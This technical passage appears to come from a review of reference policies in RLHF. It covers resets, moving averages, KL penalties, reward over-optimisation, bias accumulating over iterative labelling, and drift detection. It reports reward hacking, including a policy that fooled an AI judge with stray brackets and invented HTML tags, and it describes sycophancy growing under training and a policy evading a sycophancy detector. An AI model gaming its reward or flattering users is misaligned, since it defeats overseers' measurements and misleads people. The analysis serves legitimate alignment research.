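When η = 1, the reference is fixed, and the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward gradient. With any smaller η, the policy slows down but keeps moving for as long as the reward gradient lasts. For example, if η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, it moves at half the speed it would have without a penalty. Raising β slows it further, but once αβλ exceeds η, the policy overshoots its reference at every update. If αβλ exceeds 1 + η, the swings grow until training breaks down.

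### Why not just lower β?

Exact resets and a smaller β have the same optimum, so a developer could skip the resets and use a weaker penalty from the start. But training may not reach that optimum in a reasonable time.

Policy-gradient methods adjust a response in proportion to how often the policy writes it. Suppose the starting model gives the best answer, worth one point, one time in six. Half the time it gives a decent answer worth 0.9 points, and the rest of the time it gives one of thousands of wrong answers worth nothing. The average reward is 0.617, so the best and the decent answer are both above average. Training strengthens both, but it strengthens the decent one more because the policy writes it three times as often.

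One exact REINFORCE update, with a learning rate of 0.2 and a separate adjustable weight for every answer, raises the decent answer's share from 50.0% to 50.6% and the average reward to 0.621. It also lowers the best answer's share from 16.67% to 16.61%.

An exact reset step can't do this. It multiplies the best answer's probability by a larger factor than any other answer's, so the best answer's share always rises.

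In this small example the best answer loses a little ground and eventually recovers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which it nearly disappears, which they call coverage collapse. The problem has one prompt, rewards no greater than 1, and a starting model that gives a best response at least one time in six. They prove that REINFORCE first drives the best response to near-zero probability, even as the average reward climbs. Getting within ε of the maximum reward, and staying there, takes at least on the order of

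exp(c/√ε) / (α√ε)

updates for some constant c. The result applies to any ε up to 1/64, any learning rate α up to 0.2, and any KL penalty towards the starting model, including none. It assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise plays no part. Each response also has its own weight, as in the example above, so an update to one response cannot spill over into another through shared features.

The KL penalty has to be weak, so it doesn't prevent the collapse. A strong penalty would keep the policy too close to the starting model to come within ε of the maximum. With β = 0.01, a response that has become a million times rarer gets a bonus of only 0.14 points, which is too little to bring it back quickly.

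The theorem proves that such problems exist, but not how often language models encounter them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues expect the collapse to persist in the more complicated conditions of real training, since it already occurs in such a simple setting.

With resets, the developer can keep β large, and the policy never has to move far in a single step. The steps don't have to be exact. If each one ends close enough to its own optimum, the final policy's shortfall is at most β·log(2C)/T. On most prompts, the policy also stays at least half as likely as the starting model to give a best response.

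"Close enough" is very strict, however. The allowed KL distance from each step's optimum is

1 / (64 · C · T² · log(eT))

With C = 5 and β = 1, the guarantee requires 24 steps to get within 0.1 of the maximum, and each step must end within about 0.0000013 of its optimum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues observe that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, so ordinary training probably falls far short of this. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less exact procedure may still work well without the guarantee.

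To show that an algorithm can meet it, they assume that the model's internal features are frozen, that training adjusts only a set of weights on top, and that the reward is a linear function of the same features. Under those assumptions, a simplified version of PPO with resets needs a number of updates that grows as C/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the features and rewards. Halving ε therefore takes roughly eight times as many updates. The rates leave out constants, so the advantage over a fixed reference may appear only when a developer wants a nearly perfect policy. Real training changes every layer of the network, and the proofs treat a whole response as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens. The numerical demonstration uses a variant of the constructed problem, with exact gradients, rather than a language model.

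In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared resets with a lower β in language models, using the Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models and models from Qwen 2.5, an open family made by Alibaba. An 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model relabelled the training pairs and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

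| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
| DPO with resets | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

With GRPO, resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made no real difference for the other. The researchers tuned β separately for each method. On the Pythia models they tried values between 0.03 and 0.1 with a fixed reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets, so the runs with resets had a much stronger penalty at any given moment. On the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets. A schedule that kept the starting model as the reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in stage i beat a constant β but also fell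 short of the resets. If every stage had reached its exact optimum, the schedule and the resets would have produced identical policies. However, resets used many more gradient steps, so some of their advantage may come from longer training.

The coverage theory predicts this pattern, but Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues explain it differently. Just after a reset, the policy changes quickly and the gradient is large. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flat region, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. In their runs, the training reward model also predicted the gold model's preferences better in those regions. The next stage starts from a policy whose text the reward model scores more accurately, and the penalty keeps the policy near that starting point.

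Neither paper tests the two explanations against each other. One could do so by tracking how often the policy generates the responses that the gold model scores highest. If the coverage explanation is right, a run with a low β should stop generating many of them early in training.

### Moving references in other experiments

The earliest of these methods, TR-DPO, is for offline training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to stop DPO from moving probability onto responses missing from the dataset. TR-DPO updates DPO's reference during training, either by resets or by a moving average. As DPO widens the gap between a chosen and a rejected response, its loss flattens and the gradient shrinks. If both responses have been losing probability, the small gradient does little to reverse the fall. DPO measures the gap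 relative to the reference, so updating the reference brings the gap back towards zero and makes the gradient larger again.

GPT-4 judged TR-DPO against ordinary DPO on 500 test prompts per task. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| Pythia model | Dialogue, moving average | Dialogue, resets | Summaries, moving average | Summaries, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
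| 6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| 12B | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |

With 500 prompts, each of these differences has a standard error of about four points, so most of them could be noise. The 8.4-point gain cited in the paper's introduction is the best result for resets. The results on AlpacaEval 2 are stronger. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 18.2% with ordinary DPO, 27.3% with the moving average and 27.7% with resets. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO score from an earlier paper whose set-up they had copied. The gain was only two to three points when they started from the version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained as an assistant.

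On the Pythia models, they preferred to keep 40% of the old moving average at each update, which by the formula above puts the reference only two-thirds of an update behind the policy. A reference that close can't constrain the policy. Its effect must come mainly from the DPO loss, which keeps weighting each pair's gradient at about half the maximum instead of reducing the weight once the policy ranks the pair correctly.

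Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how quality changed with KL divergence from the starting model. Ordinary DPO and TR-DPO did equally well at small divergences, but at larger ones DPO got worse sooner and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. This result rests on GPT-4's ratings of answers to 150 provocative prompts. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that resets made almost no difference to DPO in their summary experiments. They speculate that DPO doesn't benefit because it has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

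With online DPO, keeping the reference fixed can cause a more obvious failure. In the maths experiments of *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the policy's answers sometimes collapsed in length, and validation reward fell, unless they updated the reference along with the generating model. Faster training made a collapse more likely. They suspect it happened because the model's answers were mostly either very short or very long.

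A fixed reference can't rule this out, because the DPO loss constrains only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. On instruction following, the answers grew longer instead, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. A moving reference would not correct that. To deal with it, the researchers chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward.

ProRL, a 2025 method, is the best-known example of resets in long runs on reasoning tasks. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training with automatically checked answers stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL divergence from a fixed reference builds up and dominates the objective. If the divergence over a long answer reaches 100 and β is 0.01, the penalty is one point, which could cancel the whole reward for a correct answer. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a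 recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser, clearing its running averages of past gradients.

The timing of a reset matters because the new reference is a copy of the policy at that point. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a method for stabilising reasoning training with samples from outside the current policy. Resetting its reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance than never resetting. The researchers also started the method from two checkpoints of the same model, one at its best and one taken 60 steps later, after performance had dropped. Both improved, but the better checkpoint led to a markedly higher peak. A fixed reset schedule doesn't check for such a drop, so it can make a degraded policy the new reference.

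Using a moving average as the reference policy avoids having to choose a single moment to copy, and one bad update hardly affects it. Zhang and Ba tested one with GRPO on tasks with checkable answers. For maths, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its average score across six benchmarks was 43.0% before training, 50.3% after ordinary GRPO and 52.8% with their method. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it scored 50.8% after ordinary GRPO and 53.9% with their method. The chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts also improved, which suggests that the policy had not simply narrowed to a few familiar solutions. Zhang and Ba attribute these gains to the moving average in their results section, but in the abstract they credit it together with a second change, a better way to calculate the KL penalty.

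The search experiments separate the effects of the two changes. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions using a search engine. The scores are averages over seven datasets.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a moving-average reference | 34.8% |
| The same, with the more exact KL calculation | 42.3% |

The moving average alone added 3.6 points. The other 7.5 came from the KL calculation, which compares the policy and reference across the 32 tokens most likely under the reference at each position and estimates the rest by sampling. Ordinary GRPO uses only the token the policy sampled. The paper's headline improvement of about 36% therefore came more from the better KL calculation than from the moving reference. An older method that also has a moving-average reference, but penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, scored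 only 10.6%.

Zhang and Ba got the best results with η = 0.99 and an update to the average every ten training steps. With these settings, the reference lags a steadily moving policy by roughly 1,000 steps, compared with less than one step in TR-DPO. Both references are moving averages, but Zhang and Ba's constrains the policy far more.

### When the reward is wrong

Huang, Jiang and colleagues count a method as successful if it reaches the highest possible reward. That is the right goal when a program checks the answers, but in preference training the highest-scoring responses are often ones that the reward model overrates. If the "good" response in the first example were only overrated, the fixed reference would have stopped it at 40%, while resetting the reference would have raised it to 97%.

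Those who favour moving references and those who favour fixed ones are therefore partly addressing different problems. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, goes further than moving the reference and drops it altogether, along with the KL penalty. The paper accepts that RLHF should keep a model near its starting point, but argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far away from it. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a check on the final answer, so the policy has no learned scorer to exploit.

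Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues provide the clearest test of how much the reliability of the reward matters. They trained two Qwen models on GSM8K, the school maths problems, first with a program that checked the answers and then with a small language model as the judge. The judge could see the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. In both cases the reward included points for formatting. These are the percentages of test problems that the trained models solved:

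| Training | Checked by program, 0.5B | Checked by program, 1.5B | Scored by a judge, 0.5B | Scored by a judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made little difference to the larger one. When the judge checked them instead, the larger model trained without the penalty solved only 1.9% of the problems, far fewer than before training, because it had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Adding the KL penalty prevented most of this decline.

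Gradient regularisation, the option in the last row, needs no reference policy. It builds on the idea that a policy exploiting an error in the reward often sits on a sharp peak. Two responses that mean nearly the same thing should deserve nearly the same reward, so if a few brackets raise the score by three points, the scorer is probably wrong about at least one of them. The method steers training away from such peaks by maximising

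E[r(x,y)] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J here is the expected reward without a KL penalty, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the term. In practice, the program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set-up, where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

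The proof behind the method assumes that responses vary continuously and that the true reward changes smoothly between similar ones. Neither assumption fits text very well, since changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues also warn that a reward model can be wrong across a broad, flat region, where the method could make matters worse, though they did not see this happen.

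The experiments compared all the options on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The scores are win rates against a set of reference answers.

| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
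| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

On AlpacaFarm, resets, which had worked so well on summaries, were no better than a fixed reference, and for the largest model they were 3.6 points worse. The quality of the reward models may explain the difference. The researchers trained the reward models for summaries on 278,496 preference pairs, but had 86,016 pairs for the two smaller AlpacaFarm models and only 43,008 for the largest, where resets did worst against the fixed reference. They also repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with three reward models. Gradient regularisation had its biggest lead when the reward model was weak, while resets did slightly better with the most accurate one. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a developer can let the reference move further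 when the reward is more trustworthy.

If that is right, the choice of reference depends on how the developer updates the reward model. All the language-model experiments in this section paired the moving reference with a fixed reward. Asghari and colleagues instead combine a moving average with a reward model that learns from new labels on the current policy's responses. The new labels can then correct some of the reward errors that a fixed reference would otherwise have to keep the policy away from, provided they arrive before the policy has changed much.

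## How bias accumulates

New labels on the current policy's responses correct some errors in the reward and repeat others. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw, and the chatbot can either praise the plan or point out the flaw. Preference training can end up favouring praise, for four reasons.

A rater who clicks the wrong button adds random noise to the labels. These mistakes favour praise as often as criticism, so they cancel out as the number of labels grows.

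Most raters may enjoy praise, or think it polite, and choose it even when criticism would be more useful. New raters from the same population share this bias, so their labels repeat it and only make the reward model more confident. A shared bias can also be temporary. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a shift in the raters' own state can enter the reward model in the same way.

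The reward model may also make a mistake that raters would not. If good advice in its training data usually came as a bulleted list, the model may give a high score to a bulleted list of compliments, and the policy will then write more of them. Raters who see these lists will vote against them, and their new labels will correct the error. Such mistakes are common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests preference models on pairs that isolate a suspected bias, and finds that the models disagree with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations.

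Finally, the policy determines which responses raters see. If a share f of its responses are flattering and the rest are critical, a random pair contains one of each with probability 2f(1 − f). That is half of all pairs when f is 50%, but only 2% when f is 99%, or about one pair in a batch of 64. In the other pairs, both responses are flattering, so the labels can't show that criticism is better. Choosing each pair from 16 responses, as Asghari and colleagues do, helps a little, but when f is 99%, only about 15% of prompts produce any critical responses among the 16.

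### Bias grows faster than noise

When the developer keeps resetting the reference policy, the scores from every step add up in the exponent of the final policy, as the previous section showed. Suppose the flattering and critical responses are equally good and equally common at the start. At step t, the reward model scores the flattering one higher by b + ε_t, where b is a constant bias and ε_t is independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After T exact steps,

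log( share flattering / share critical ) = ( T·b + Σ ε_t ) / β

The bias contributes T·b, while the noise typically contributes only σ√T because its positive and negative values partly cancel. The table uses b = 0.1, β = 1 and σ = 0.5. The shares leave out the noise.

| Steps | Total bias | Typical total noise | Share flattering, with resets | Share flattering, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
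| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 73% | 52% |
| 20 | 2 | 2.2 | 88% | 52% |
| 50 | 5 | 3.5 | 99% | 52% |

In the first step, the noise is five times as large as the bias, so anyone looking at the scores would miss the bias. The accumulated bias becomes as large as the accumulated noise after (σ/b)² steps, which is 25 here.

With a fixed reference, the bias doesn't accumulate, because the optimal policy depends only on the latest scores and the starting model. The bias contributes b/β however long training lasts, so the share stays at 52%. The developer would have to lower β to 0.02 for the share to reach 99%. A moving-average reference doesn't prevent accumulation, because it keeps following the policy.

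Real differences in quality also add up with resets. If the critical response is 0.3 points better, that outweighs the bias, and flattery almost disappears. Resets therefore turn a small preference in either direction into a near certainty, and a bias of 0.1 does harm only where the better response is better by less than 0.1. This may be why resets raised win rates on Reddit summaries in experiments by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, despite the reward model's errors.

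The calculation assumes exact steps, which ordinary training probably doesn't achieve, so fifty resets may have a much smaller effect in practice. It also assumes that the bias never changes, but raters who like a little praise may dislike a lot of it.

The √T growth depends on the noise being independent from step to step, which requires new labels and a reward model that does not retain its old errors. If the reward model is frozen, the noise in its one set of labels produces the same error at every step, and the total error grows in proportion to T, as a bias does. A reward model that is updated gradually falls between these two cases. If its errors last about 20 steps, the total noise is about 4.5 (√20) times as large, and the bias does not exceed it until about step 500.

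### Over-optimisation in one round and in four

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of what happens when a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes. They optimised policies against small "proxy" reward models trained on the choices of a large "gold" one. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, following

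R(d) = d·(a − c·log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence from the starting model, and a and c are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks when log d = a/c − 1. The improvement falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger proxy reward models and more labels delay the decline. Gao and colleagues report that a larger policy did not over-optimise noticeably more, and that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. DPO also over-optimises, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO-style methods and reports that correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation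 and may have made it worse.

These curves describe a reward model that never receives new labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking the proxy as given, without asking how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Repeated labelling changes both the amount of data and the safe distance, which is why the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues is useful.

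The reward models had only 70 or 160 million parameters, so they made mistakes the policy could exploit, and the KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policy could move far enough from its starting point to exploit them. Each round consisted of 6,000 steps of PPO, and the researchers repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. When they pooled all the labels and restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every configuration still showed some over-optimisation after four.

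Restarting the policy from the original model each round mattered, as did pooling the labels. Restarted policies improved every round. Policies that trained on labels pooled in the same way but continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting each round from weights partway between the last round's starting and finishing weights gave steady improvement on average, and worked better with the larger reward model, but the worst runs did not recover.

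Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to the loss of variety during prolonged training. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because continuing from the last policy also changed the reference model and raised the total number of PPO steps from 6,000 to 24,000. The experiment also can't detect a bias shared by all raters, since the same gold model supplied the labels and judged the results. If that model rewarded flattery, a flattering policy would have scored well.

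Collecting new labels does not necessarily make this process settle. Wolf and colleagues relate it to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data on which they are later judged. A reward model is stable in this sense if a policy trains against it, raters label that policy's responses, and refitting on those labels gives the same reward model. Repeated refitting converges quickly to a single stable reward model under conditions that include a small change in the reward model causing only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO can violate this condition. Even a stable reward model may be wrong, because one that perfectly matched raters who love flattery would also be stable.

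### Noise passed on through the reference policy

In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), Fu and Xue studied random labelling errors over three rounds of DPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote new responses each round, a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked them, and the researchers flipped a fixed share of the labels at random. One method used the previous round's policy as the reference. Their alternative used a weighted average of the starting model and all later policies, with weights learned from the preference data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

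| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

The last two rows fit the distinction between noise and bias. Labels carry no information when half of them are flipped, and the win rate hardly changes. When 70% are flipped, they favour the worse response more often than not, and the damage from this bias grows every round.

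The drop in the third round with 10% of labels flipped is harder to explain, because most of the correct signal remains. It could be chance, since the drop is only 1.8 points on about 1,000 prompts and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On prompts from a different dataset, however, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. Fu and Xue think that each round's reference passed its errors on to the next. But averaging the reference also added seven points when no labels were flipped, so it must do more than suppress noise. They did not test the simplest alternative, keeping the original model as the reference throughout.

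### Longer answers and less variety

In the instruction-following experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, the reward model's preference for long answers also hurt the model's performance outside the task. After online DPO on chat prompts, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they mixed in maths problems checked by a program, accuracy instead rose from 47.4% to 57.3%, and the AlpacaEval 2 score was slightly higher than with chat prompts alone. A second source of reward that does not share the first one's errors can therefore prevent some of the damage.

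The researchers also measured entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. It is zero when the model always gives one token all the probability. In the maths runs, entropy fell sharply under every schedule except offline training. It may have fallen there too without the measurement showing it, because they measured entropy on the responses used for training, which in the offline case came from the starting model.

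This loss of variety occurred with a program checking the answers, so it doesn't require biased raters or a faulty reward model. Rewarding the best responses concentrates probability on them even when the reward is right. Entropy fell less in the chat runs, where the rewards are more gradual. Adding a term to the objective that favours high entropy did not reliably keep entropy stable.

Low entropy makes new human preference labels less useful for training. If a model answers a prompt in nearly the same way every time, raters can only choose between near copies. They can't express a preference against a habit that all the copies share.

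### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward increases it. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user. For the optimal policy with a KL penalty, the share changes by

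p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

where m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that agree, m_correct is the same average over those that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. For the two equally common responses with a bias of 0.1, this gives an increase of 2.5 percentage points, the same as in the first step above.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model nearly always corrects the user, so such a model is hard to make sycophantic in one step. In the exponential averages, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh many with low scores, and the high-scoring responses count for more as β falls.

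With resets, drift can even reverse direction partway through training. Suppose half the responses initially agree with the user and half correct them. The reward model gives every correction 0.5 points. It gives 99% of agreeing responses almost nothing, but the other 1% are charming enough to get 5 points. With β = 10, agreement falls to 49% after one exact step and 46% after five. But the charming responses become more common with each step, and agreement rises to 60% after ten steps and 90% after fifteen. A developer who checked only the first few steps would conclude that training was reducing sycophancy.

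To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

The researchers then let a model write N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the theory well, because the same optimisation had opposite effects depending on the reward. However, the experiment tested selection from one model's responses rather than training over many rounds, so the growth over fifty steps is still a calculation rather than an observed result.

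Shapira and colleagues trace the bias back to raters. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model with unlimited data favours agreement exactly when raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive. Only pairs with one response of each kind provide this information, and these pairs become rare as the policy grows more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, because the people asking often hold the misconception in the question. If so, a product that learns from its users would be more prone to this bias than one that learns from hired raters, but the paper includes no test of this.

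Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. The smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing is

λ = max( 0, β · log(m_agree / m_correct) )

In the two-response example this equals 0.1, which cancels the bias exactly. The penalty requires a program that can recognise agreement with a false belief. The policy may learn to evade this program, for example by endorsing the belief through selective emphasis.

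### Models that judge their own output

Some developers have the model judge its own responses instead of using human raters. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) traces this approach to a method called Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model writes responses, picks the better ones and trains on the result. Any bias in the model's judgments then affects both the responses it writes and its next round of judging.

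*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a simple version of this loop, in which the reward is the log-probability that the current model assigns to its own response. Putting that reward into the formula for one exact step, with the current model as the reference, gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, every step squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a model starts with a 60% preference for one of two answers, the preference grows to 69% after one step, 84% after two and 96% after three. The odds grow much faster than under a constant bias because the bias increases at each step. Training therefore makes the model give its most likely answer consistently, which is useful when that answer is right but makes the model consistently wrong when it isn't. Nothing in the loop can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

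Using a language model as the judge introduces other biases. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own responses over equally good ones from other models, nine disfavoured them, and three showed almost no bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found self-preference in two reasoning models, so the ability to reason at length does not eliminate it. These results apply most directly when a model compares its own text with another model's. In a loop where the model judges two of its own responses, a general preference for its own text cancels out, and the bias depends on which of its own habits it prefers.

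Meta-Rewarding is one attempt to improve the judge. The same model also compares its own judgements and trains on the better ones. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), this brought the model's judgements closer to those of people and GPT-4 than ordinary self-rewarding did, but the gains slowed in later rounds. The survey warns that optimisation dynamics alone can make a self-trained model worse, even when the reward is sound. The loss of entropy in the maths runs is consistent with this.

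### Does removing rounds make it worse?

Experiments on restarting provide the best evidence that it might. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical and effusive tone, then trained them repeatedly with DPO. In each cycle, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version, a preference close to the constant bias in the calculation above.

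When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, these two traits grew in most configurations, and in some runs they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow. In the one exception, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, growth stopped after the second cycle. An AI judge still rated the continued models as fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. A developer who relied on ordinary quality scores might therefore miss the change.

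Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of cycles that build on one another. Their experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and nobody in the loop could object to an excessive response. Real users might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme, or they might get used to it and come to like it more.

Training without rounds also removes the pause in which a developer could repair the reward model. A developer who discovers a careless rater's labels between rounds can delete them and retrain the reward model and the language model from their original weights. In a continuous run, deleting the labels doesn't undo their effect on either model. The developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint and lose everything learned since, or keep going and hope that new labels outweigh the careless ones.

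The main counterargument is that continuous training exposes the reward model's mistakes sooner. In the periodic method of Asghari and colleagues, the policy makes 400 updates against a frozen reward model in the first round and 3,200 in the eighth, because each round goes through all the prompts so far. In their continuous method, the reward model learns from new labels after every two policy updates. The labels also become more informative about a mistake as the policy exploits it more often. If 1% of responses exploit the mistake, a batch of 64 random pairs will contain about one pair that compares a response that exploits it with one that doesn't. If 10% do, the batch will contain about 12 such pairs.

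How much this helps depends on how quickly the reward model learns. Suppose an exploiting response is really 0.1 points worse than an honest one, but the reward model initially overrates it by 0.5. Both responses start with a 50% share, β = 1, and the reference resets after every exact step. If new labels remove a tenth of the remaining error at each step, the exploiting response's share peaks at 92% after about 15 steps and returns to 50% at about step 50. If they remove half the remaining error, its share peaks at 64% and returns to 50% after about ten steps.

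Even after the reward model is nearly right, the policy takes time to recover because the reference has moved with the policy. With a fixed reference, or a restart from the original model, the optimum for the corrected reward is immediately just under 50%. If the two responses were equally good, the corrected reward would not push a policy with a moving reference back at all.

Fast labelling therefore helps most with the reward model's own mistakes. It does not reduce a bias that raters share, and frequent resets can make such a bias grow faster if each step gets close to its optimum. For random noise, the effect depends on whether the reward model averages enough labels before the policy is updated.

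No experiment described here tests all of this together. Wolf et al. and Roe et al. both found restarting safer than continuing, but they trained in rounds and also changed the reference model whenever they continued from the last model. Continuing from the latest weights while keeping the original model as the reference would show whether the harm comes from the starting weights or the changed reference.

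Asghari and colleagues compared continuous training with rounds, but their simulated rater also judged the results, so the comparison could not reveal a bias in the rater. A better test would give both methods the same number of labels from raters with a known bias, then have an unbiased judge compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

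## Detecting drift without round boundaries

A developer who trains in rounds can check for a growing bias at the end of each round. At that point, the developer has a frozen model to test, a dataset written by one known model, a before-and-after comparison, a checkpoint to return to, and time to decide what to do next. A developer who trains continuously has to get each of these in another way.

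### Replacing what a round provides

Scheduled snapshots can stand in for the frozen model. The training program saves a copy every few hours, and testers examine the copy while training goes on. Storing the copies is cheap, since a 9-billion-parameter model takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a month of copies saved every five hours takes up about 2.6 terabytes. Testing time is a harder problem. If a thorough safety test takes two days, the product may be nine or ten versions further on when the results arrive. The developer can keep training and release only snapshots that have passed, but then users give feedback on responses from an older model. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that, before an update is accepted, testers should evaluate the model with the memory, tools and workflows it will have in use.

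Without rounds, a dataset no longer comes from one known model, so every response needs a tag recording the version of the policy that produced it. In the continuous method of Asghari and colleagues, 20,000 labels come from about 310 versions of the policy, with only 64 labels each, and tags let an analyst group those labels later. The tags should also identify the reward model in use, and a system that swaps weights in the middle of a response needs a tag for each token. The log also has to include the text of each response. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tried to trace a behaviour to individual responses, but the training logs held only hashes, short codes computed from the text, so Nautiyal had to analyse newly generated responses.

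For the before-and-after comparison, the developer needs two frozen models, the previous snapshot and a much earlier one. Asghari and colleagues score every policy against the starting model to show the total change, which KL divergence from a moving reference doesn't measure. In a live product, the developer can also keep a small, random share of users on an old version. If complaints rise in both groups, the cause is probably a change in the users or their requests, not the new model.

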